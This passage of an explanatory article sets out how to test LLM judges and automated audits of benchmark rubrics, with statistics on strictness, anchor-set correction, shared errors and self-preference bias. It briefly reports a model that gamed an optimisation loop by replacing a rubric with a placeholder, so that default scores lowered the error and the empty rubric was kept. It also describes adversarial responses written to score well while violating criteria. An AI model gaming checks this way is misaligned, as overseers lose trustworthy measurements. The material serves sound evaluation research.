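A simpler explanation may be that the share of good proofs varies between fields while DeepSeek-V3's error rates stay the same. Suppose it fails 12.3% of good proofs and passes 39.6% of flawed ones in every field. In a field where 95% of the proofs are good, it would pass 85% of all proofs and look too strict. In a field where 45% are good, it would pass 61% and look too lenient. A change from harsh to generous therefore doesn't establish that the judge's threshold has moved, but error rates for each field would.

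Within a single task, a judge's strictness can be quite consistent across different aspects of quality. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) compared five judges of customer-support conversations, and Gemma-4-31B gave higher average marks than the other four on all five aspects.

It can be accurate to call a model strict when the claim is limited to one version, one prompt and one kind of material, but the evidence doesn't support calling a model strict in general. It also doesn't support the broader claim that language models are lenient judges, since most were too generous with proofs and nearly all were stricter than people with essays.

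### Correcting a judge with an anchor set

If a judge's strictness doesn't transfer from one kind of material to another, users have to measure it on their own material. They can compare the judge's marks with human marks on an anchor set, then use the average difference to correct all the judge's other marks. Sunkavalli tested this after the registered part of the study, so the results are exploratory.

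On the Portuguese essays, the typical error (the root mean square difference from the human mark) averaged 191 points across the judges. Correcting the offset reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10. A linear correction, which also adjusts how widely the marks spread, reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of marks did worse, at 178, because it overfitted the small sample.

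The remaining error is large because a constant correction removes only one part of it:

$$\text{total error}^2 = \text{offset}^2 + \text{remaining error}^2$$

Removing the offset of 189 points reduces Sonnet 4.6's error from 243 points to 153. Removing Llama 3.3's offset of 30 points reduces its error only from 183 to 180. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest of the 12 judges, therefore has the smallest remaining error, and Llama 3.3, the only lenient one, has the largest. Giving every essay the average human mark would produce an error of about 180 points, so even a corrected judge improves on that only modestly. Errors in the human marks make all of these figures larger.

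With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which reduced the total error from 57% to 26%. The correction improves the threshold but not the judge's ability to tell stronger essays from weaker ones. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

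Users can't adjust a yes/no verdict by adding a few points, but if the evaluator gives a graded verdict, they can move the threshold for "yes". Anthropic did this when comparing Claude and GPT-5 as graders of whether a response acknowledged opposing views. Claude gave a probability and GPT-5 gave only a yes/no answer, so Anthropic lowered Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5 as closely as possible. This makes the two graders comparable, but only human verdicts can show whether either is too strict or too lenient.

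A correction is valid only while the judge stays the same. In a simulation of the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, correcting each version separately with 100 anchor essays reduced the false decline of 133 points to almost nothing on average. The result of any single use would typically still be off by 6 or 7 points.

Users can detect a change by having the old and new versions mark the same anchor essays. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but it often missed the smallest, a 19-point shift in Opus. If the difference between two versions varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 50/√20, or about 11 points, so a shift of 19 is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points, and the test detected the Opus shift 99%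 of the time. The size of an anchor set should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would affect a decision.

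## What tests would show that an automated audit is reliable?

Anchor items with human marks can show that a judge is too strict, but they can't show whether an auditor was right to flag a criterion or whether the rewrite improved it. Suppose a team audits a benchmark the size of MoReBench and wants to know whether to trust the new scores. It could run these nine tests:

| Test | What it can detect | What would count against the audit |
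|---|---|---|
| Experts label flagged and unflagged criteria | False flags and missed defects | Many flags are false, or many unflagged criteria are defective |
| The auditor checks sound criteria mixed with planted defects | Kinds of defect that the auditor overlooks | It flags planted defects hardly more often than sound criteria |
| The auditor repeats the audit, also with a reworded standard | Flags that depend on chance or phrasing | Many verdicts change |
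| Another model audits the same criteria | Flags peculiar to one model | The conclusion depends on the auditor |
| Experts compare each rewrite with the original | Lost or added requirements | The defect doesn't explain the differences |
| The rewriter also rewrites sound criteria | Rewrites that make any criterion easier | Scores on the sound criteria rise |
| The judge scores deliberately damaged responses | Criteria that accept bad answers | Damage costs fewer points than before |
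| Experts rate whole responses | Scores that no longer reflect quality | Scores match the ratings less well |
| The team compares the models' errors | Shared blind spots and favouritism | The reviewer repeats most of the auditor's errors |

Before running the tests, the team should decide how bad a result it would accept, as Sunkavalli did by pre-registering the study of essay judges. Otherwise the team could easily find reasons why a poor result doesn't matter.

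### Which criteria should experts label?

The sample that experts review has to include criteria the auditor passed as well as those it flagged, because reviewing only the flagged criteria can reveal false flags but not missed defects. It has to mix the two in random order so that the experts can't tell which are which. The experts should judge whether each criterion is defective before they see the auditor's reasons, because a fluent explanation might persuade them of a fault they wouldn't have found themselves.

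Suppose the auditor flags 44% of the criteria, as in the MoReBench audit, and experts label a random 200 of the flagged criteria and 200 of the others. They find defects in 150 of the flagged criteria (75%) and in 30 of the unflagged ones (15%). The defective share of the whole benchmark is then

$$0.44 \times 0.75 + 0.56 \times 0.15 = 0.41$$

with a margin of about 4 points. The same labels show that the auditor finds about 80% of the defects and passes about 81% of the sound criteria.

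In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) did part of this for their benchmark of AI agents. Two reviewers examined the rubrics of 180 of its 300 tasks. They judged that the rubric matched the ability the task was meant to test in 94.4% of these tasks, covered the main conditions for success in 96.1%, and relied on evidence the grader had in 97.2%. The reviewers practised on a shared set of examples, worked independently from written instructions, and then discussed their disagreements.

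This is more human checking than most benchmarks report, but it would not be enough to validate an audit. The reviewers judged each rubric as a whole, so a single bad criterion might not have changed their answer. They were doctoral students in computer science, but the tasks include labour law, clinical pharmacy and seismic design. The sample also contained no deliberately faulty rubrics, so the high approval rates could mean either that the rubrics are good or that the reviewers were lenient.

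Another study in the same paper had better controls. Ye and colleagues asked people to settle 27 cases in which two grading systems disagreed about whether there was a safety or robustness failure. They mixed in 100 cases on which the systems agreed, 50 with a failure and 50 without. The reviewers confirmed 94% of the agreed failures and 96% of the agreed passes, so they were not just approving or rejecting everything. A review of the criteria an audit flags needs similar controls, with some clearly sound criteria and some clearly defective ones mixed in.

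### How many labels are enough?

For a share $p$ estimated from $n$ labelled criteria, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an auditor passes 90 of 100 sound criteria, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%, a margin of error of about 6 points. Halving that margin takes about four times as many labels. An expert would need 20 hours to label 400 criteria at three minutes each.

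Much smaller checks provide little evidence about reliability. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a study of whether responses can exploit model-written rubrics, included a human check of 40 items, which found one false positive and one false negative. As the paper notes, this can't rule out errors in either direction. If 20 of the 40 items were true negatives, for instance, one false positive would be compatible with an underlying false positive rate from 0.1% to 25%.

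These margins also hold only if each label adds independent information. Criteria in one rubric share an author and a scenario, so an auditor that misreads the scenario may get several of them wrong. The sample should therefore cover as many rubrics as possible, with only a few criteria from each.

### From the flagged share to the defective share

Sometimes a team knows an auditor's error rates only from another test, such as one with planted defects. It can then correct the flag rate with the earlier formula for the defective share. Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect diagnostic tests and write it in terms of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of sound criteria that the auditor passes):

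$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria in MoReBench, but the share of defective criteria this implies depends on the model's error rates. If it had the same error rates as the invented auditor A (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), the estimated share would be 0.14/0.6, or 23%. If it had those of the invented auditor B (sensitivity 0.7, specificity 0.9), the estimate would be 0.34/0.6, or 57%. Nobody has published a measurement of GPT-5.4's error rates on these criteria.

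Uncertainty about the error rates makes the corrected share uncertain too. If the specificity of 0.7 came from 100 labelled sound criteria, its margin of error would be 9 percentage points, and the corrected share could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. For B, the range would be 52% to 61%. A strict auditor's flag rate is therefore weaker evidence about the benchmark, even before we allow for uncertainty about sensitivity.

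The correction works only if the error rates were measured on material similar to the benchmark. Planted defects are probably easier to find than natural ones, so a test with them may overstate sensitivity. If B found 90% of planted defects but only 70% of natural ones, using the planted rate would give a corrected share of 43% instead of 57%. Some mismatches produce an impossible result. With 44% of the criteria flagged, a measured specificity below 56% would imply a negative number of defects, so the sound criteria used to measure it must have been harder to recognise as sound than those in the benchmark.

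### Planted defects, repeated runs and other auditors

Planted defects are still useful because a random sample may contain few examples of the rarer faults. The experts first agree on a set of sound criteria. Someone then damages half of them, for example by narrowing "considers what honesty requires" to "argues that praising the meal would be a lie", and the auditor checks the whole set. The results should appear separately for each kind of defect, since a good average can hide a complete failure on one kind, such as the one Qi and colleagues found with ungrounded criteria. The set should also include a few sound criteria that are essential, such as telling a user in danger to call an ambulance, because an auditor that flags those is not safe to run without supervision.

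Repeating the audit is cheap and needs no experts. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two runs of the same judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, the verdicts matched in 71 of 82 cases. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on 500 pairs of responses, with rubrics from several sources. Depending on the source, at least one run departed from the majority on 14 to 38% of the pairs. The average run departed less often than that. If each run had a 6% chance of departing from the majority, about 27% of the pairs would include a dissenting run. Taking the majority of several runs can reduce this noise.

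A harder test is whether the auditor's flags stay the same when the standard is reworded. *ForestBench* (2026), a study of how groups of AI agents work together, had one model diagnose the failures in 100 records using three versions of the same rubric. The kappa between versions was only 0.13 to 0.35 for the kind of structural failure and 0.54 to 0.62 for where the first error occurred. The paper therefore relies on broad categories of repair rather than exact frequencies. If an auditor's flags were this sensitive to phrasing, the flag rate would depend on the prompt's wording as much as on the benchmark.

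The team should report kappa as well as the percentage of matching verdicts. If two audits each flag 44% of the criteria and agree on 80% of the verdicts, kappa is only about 0.59.

Repeating the audit with a second model can show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of auditor, as it probably would to some extent on MoReBench. Comparing models can also help discard bad candidates before anyone pays experts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used four checks that need no expert labels to screen judges for a dental hygiene tutor. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared each local judge with two commercial ones, tested for family bias, and checked whether the final decision changed with the judge. They stress that judges can pass all four checks and still be inaccurate, because they may share a bias.

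### Does the rewrite keep the meaning?

Reviewers need a more specific question than whether two criteria mean the same thing. Roy and colleagues merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Experts can apply this test to a rewritten criterion by looking for a response that meets one version but not the other.

A rewrite of a criterion that was too narrow should differ from the original, so the experts also have to decide whether the flagged defect explains the difference. In the MoReBench example about ignoring a therapist's advice, the rewrite dropped the bad precedent and added the user's reasons for hesitating. If the original was too narrow, a good rewrite would also accept other consequences of ignoring the advice. That defect doesn't justify adding a requirement about the user's hesitation, which could make a response fail for omitting something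 the experts never asked for.

The experts should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which is the rewrite. If they find unexplained differences in, say, a quarter of the rewrites, the new scores don't measure what the benchmark's developers intended.

### Rewriting criteria that need no rewrite

In Zhu and Lazar's rescoring, scores held steady on the criteria that the audit had left unchanged, which ruled out a change in the judge. The rewriting model might still make every criterion it rewrites easier to meet. The steady scores can't test for this, because the model didn't rewrite those criteria.

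To test whether rewriting alone raises scores, the team can tell the rewriter that some sound criteria are defective and have it rewrite them with the flagged ones. The sound criteria should be about as hard to meet as the flagged ones, since scores on criteria that models already meet have little room to rise. On MoReBench, rewriting raised the strong models' scores on flagged criteria from about 58 to 96. If their scores on the sound criteria rose from 58 to 60, most of the gain on the flagged criteria would come from repairing real defects. If they rose to 88, rewriting alone could account for 30 of the 38 points.

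A second control rewords a sound criterion without changing its meaning. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) offers a template. It gave the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, an original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order and a reworded version. The paper's own scoring method, which fixes the rubric's interpretation in advance and adjusts the scores afterwards, gave fairly stable results across the three. Roy and colleagues found less stability across five paraphrases of each criterion, with average rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on where the rubric came from. Some change in scores is therefore normal, but a consistent rise would count against the audit, because harmless rewording should lower scores about as often as it raises them.

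The opposite problem is a judge that is not sensitive enough to the wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, and the judge scored the same responses again. Its verdict reversed as expected for only 16.8% of the responses by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a LLaMA model. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because a response that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics". But a judge that does ignore the wording would make a harmful rewrite look harmless, so the controls should include some reversed criteria for which experts have worked out the right verdict.

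### Damaged responses should still lose points

Rewriting a criterion to remove an unfair requirement raises the scores of good responses, but a rewrite that makes the criterion too lenient also raises the scores of bad ones. To check for this, the team can damage good responses on purpose and compare their scores under the original and rewritten criteria.

*RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, ICML 2026) tests HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences, or adding irrelevant ones. Reversing more sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect. It often took irrelevant text in over 35% of the sentences to lower the score by even 25%.

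The rubric may be the reason that padding has little effect on a judge's scores. Most criteria test whether something is present, and padding doesn't remove it. If no criterion penalizes irrelevant material, a judge that applies the rubric correctly won't deduct anything. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend such tests as a check on what a rubric covers.

For an audit, the useful comparison is how many points the same damage to a response removes under the original criterion and under the rewritten one. For example, the response "The delay let the tumour grow. She needs to know that to choose a treatment." can be reversed to "The delay did not let the tumour grow. She doesn't need to know about it to choose a treatment." Both versions might pass a rewritten criterion that checks only whether a response "considers the harm to the patient". Only the first would pass a criterion that requires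 a specific harm as a reason for or against telling her. Reversal is therefore good at exposing criteria that reward a response just for mentioning a topic.

Suppose damaging the reasoning lowers the average score by 25 points under the original criteria (from 71 to 46) but by only 10 under the rewritten ones (from 89 to 79). The rewritten criteria would then be worse at distinguishing sound reasoning from nonsense, even if they were fairer.

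Reversing the conclusion of an answer to a moral question doesn't always make the answer worse. A good answer can conclude "Don't tell her", and MoReBench's rubrics were meant to avoid favouring one conclusion. The test should therefore reverse facts and inferences, or delete the reasons and keep the conclusion.

The team also needs deliberate attacks, because damaged responses weren't written to fool anyone. Roy and colleagues had one model write 500 responses per criterion that were supposed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and a third model, which didn't know the score, confirmed the violation. After repairs to the criteria, the rate of successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. The third model was only moderately reliable, since a majority of three human annotators agreed with 72.7% of the violations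 it reported. If that figure was the same before and after the repairs, the true rates would be about 34% and 26%.

### Do the scores still follow expert ratings?

Criteria can pass all these tests and still together measure quality poorly. To check for this, the team can have experts rate whole responses without seeing the rubric, then compare their ratings with the rubric scores from before and after the audit. For MoReBench, the expert answers written at three levels of quality would be a convenient place to start.

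PReMISE shows why no other test can replace this one. Its audit has four parts. Three models check whether each criterion is well formed, using five properties such as atomicity. Repeated runs, paraphrases and different judges measure reliability. Human preferences between pairs of responses show whether the rubric helps a judge choose the better one, and attacks measure how easily a bad response can score well. Roy and colleagues applied it to their own rubrics and to those from other methods, including AutoRule and Auto-Rubric, which also derive criteria from human preferences:

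| Rubric | Well-formed properties (of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Successful attacks | Match with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReMISE, first version | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired against attacks | 4.39 | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, selected by preference | 3.83 | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |

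Alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The repairs made the criteria better formed and harder to exploit, but the judges' choices matched human preferences no better than before. AutoRule's criteria failed more than half of the checks on form, yet judges' choices matched human preferences better with them. Judges agreed least about Auto-Rubric's criteria, yet those criteria were the hardest to exploit, perhaps partly because they applied to only 3% of the prompts in one dataset.

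An audit that checks the wording of criteria, such as whether each one tests a single thing (atomicity), may improve the wording without making the scores more valid.

PReMISE is only a partial guide to auditing a benchmark like MoReBench. It deals with general criteria that apply to many prompts, while MoReBench has separate criteria for every scenario. It used only language models to check whether the criteria were well formed. It also relied on ordinary preferences between two responses, which are a weaker standard than ratings by experts in moral philosophy, who might value an argument that most people find tedious.

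### Do the models share their errors?

A reviewing model helps only if it catches the auditor's mistakes. Suppose the auditor has flagged 30 sound criteria, and the reviewer wrongly flags 20% of sound criteria. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will clear 24 of the 30. If the reviewer repeats 80% of the auditor's errors, it will clear only six, and the team will be more confident that the other 24 are flawed.

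*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, make different mistakes from LLM judges. The paper collected 84 cases in which one decision model, Jev, was confident and wrong, and compared its answers with those of judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be about 50%, based on how often each judge gave that answer in other cases with the same criterion and the same correct label. For a second decision model, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

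More expensive models from the same three companies made nearly as many of these errors, and pooling several judges' verdicts was not clearly more accurate than using the most accurate judge alone. But some of the "errors" may be reasonable. Several people had labelled 72 of Jev's 84 cases, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those.

So choosing a reviewer from another company is not enough. The team should use its expert labels to measure what share of the auditor's errors the reviewer repeats, and compare that with the reviewer's usual error rate.

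#### Favouring one's own family

A model can also be biased when it judges its own responses. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for this using criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdicts were certain. When a response failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures might wrongly pass more than 15% of its own. On HealthBench, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

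Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of judges' bias toward their own answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Each judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, and judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much as their own.

These studies concern judges, but a rewriter could introduce a similar bias by moving criteria towards arguments that its own model family tends to make. To test this, the team can have models from several companies rewrite the same flagged criteria and rescore the same responses with each set. If GPT-5.4 gains 22 points from OpenAI's rewrites and 18 from the others, while other companies' models gain 18 from both, OpenAI's rewrites favour its own family by 4 points.

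Such a test has to be large enough to detect a moderate bias. Claw-Eval includes 38 dialogues in which Claude Opus 4.6 both plays the user and judges the result. Ye and colleagues replaced it in both roles with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first among the three models tested, leading by 5.3 points under Gemini and by 2.6 under both GPT-5.4 and Claude. But 2.6 points is a single dialogue out of 38, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

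The substitute models also have to differ enough from the model they replace. *ImpossibleRubrics* swapped its judge on 60 cases and found no change in the final verdict, but all three judges were Claude models from Anthropic. Only 10 of the cases contained a confirmed violation, so the choice of judge could have affected few verdicts.

#### Who may change what

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an incident in which a score alone decided whether to keep a change. One model rewrote the instructions that a second model, the judge, used to rate code, and the system kept whichever version brought the judge's ratings closest to the reference ratings. The rewriter replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned no usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for every one. A 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's original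 mix of 4s and 5s, so the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric.

In Wahi's later design, no component may both propose a change and apply it, and fixed checks overrule a model's approval. For a criteria audit, a program could reject any rewrite that is empty, changes the weight or turns a requirement into a fault. The team should also set aside some expert labels and not use them to improve the audit prompt. If the auditor does well on the labels used to improve its prompt but poorly on those set aside, the prompt has been tuned to particular examples.

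The labels have to come from people. In Wahi's code benchmark, engineers rated 15 of the 54 directories, and a model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers' ratings rated the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this is an example of the problem the paper describes. An auditor could agree with a model's labels just because it makes the same errors.

### What if the experts disagree?

These tests all rely on experts, who also disagree with each other, as Qi and colleagues' experts did about which rubrics were misaligned or rigid. One might object that if experts can't agree on which criteria are too narrow, their labels can't show that a model is wrong.

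DeShong and colleagues propose a test but have not yet carried it out. Experts grade the same material independently, and a judge is acceptable if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* makes the same comparison and finds very different results for different material. On essays by learners of English, human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time, while the three main language models matched the human label only 14 to 30% of the time. Human disagreement can't explain a gap that large. On answers to everyday questions, the models did better than the raters, matching 65 to 72% of the time compared with 55% for the raters.

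Even that second result needs careful interpretation, because a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68% of the time on the same answers. A model can therefore match human labels as well as a person does without assessing the quality it is meant to judge.

A weakness of DeShong and colleagues' rule is that it is easiest to pass with little data. With 20 labels, almost any auditor is statistically indistinguishable from an expert. It would be better to set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, perhaps 5 points of agreement, and collect enough labels to rule out a larger one.

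The team should report the auditor's results on criteria where all experts agree separately from its results on the rest. If the auditor makes many errors on the unanimous criteria, disagreement among the experts can't explain them. The team should also compare how often the auditor and each expert flag criteria. Suppose three experts flag 20%, 27% and 35% of a sample, and the auditor flags 44%. The auditor may seem to agree reasonably well with each expert, but it is stricter than all three, and its extra flags all push the scores in the same direction.

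The team can handle disputed criteria without deciding who is right by calculating the benchmark's scores separately with the rewrites that each expert accepts. If the average rises from 71 to 78, 80 and 83 with the three experts' rewrites, the experts agree that the original scores were too low but disagree about how much. If one expert's choices leave the average at 72, whether the original scores were too low depends on what counts as too narrow, which further testing of the auditor won't settle.
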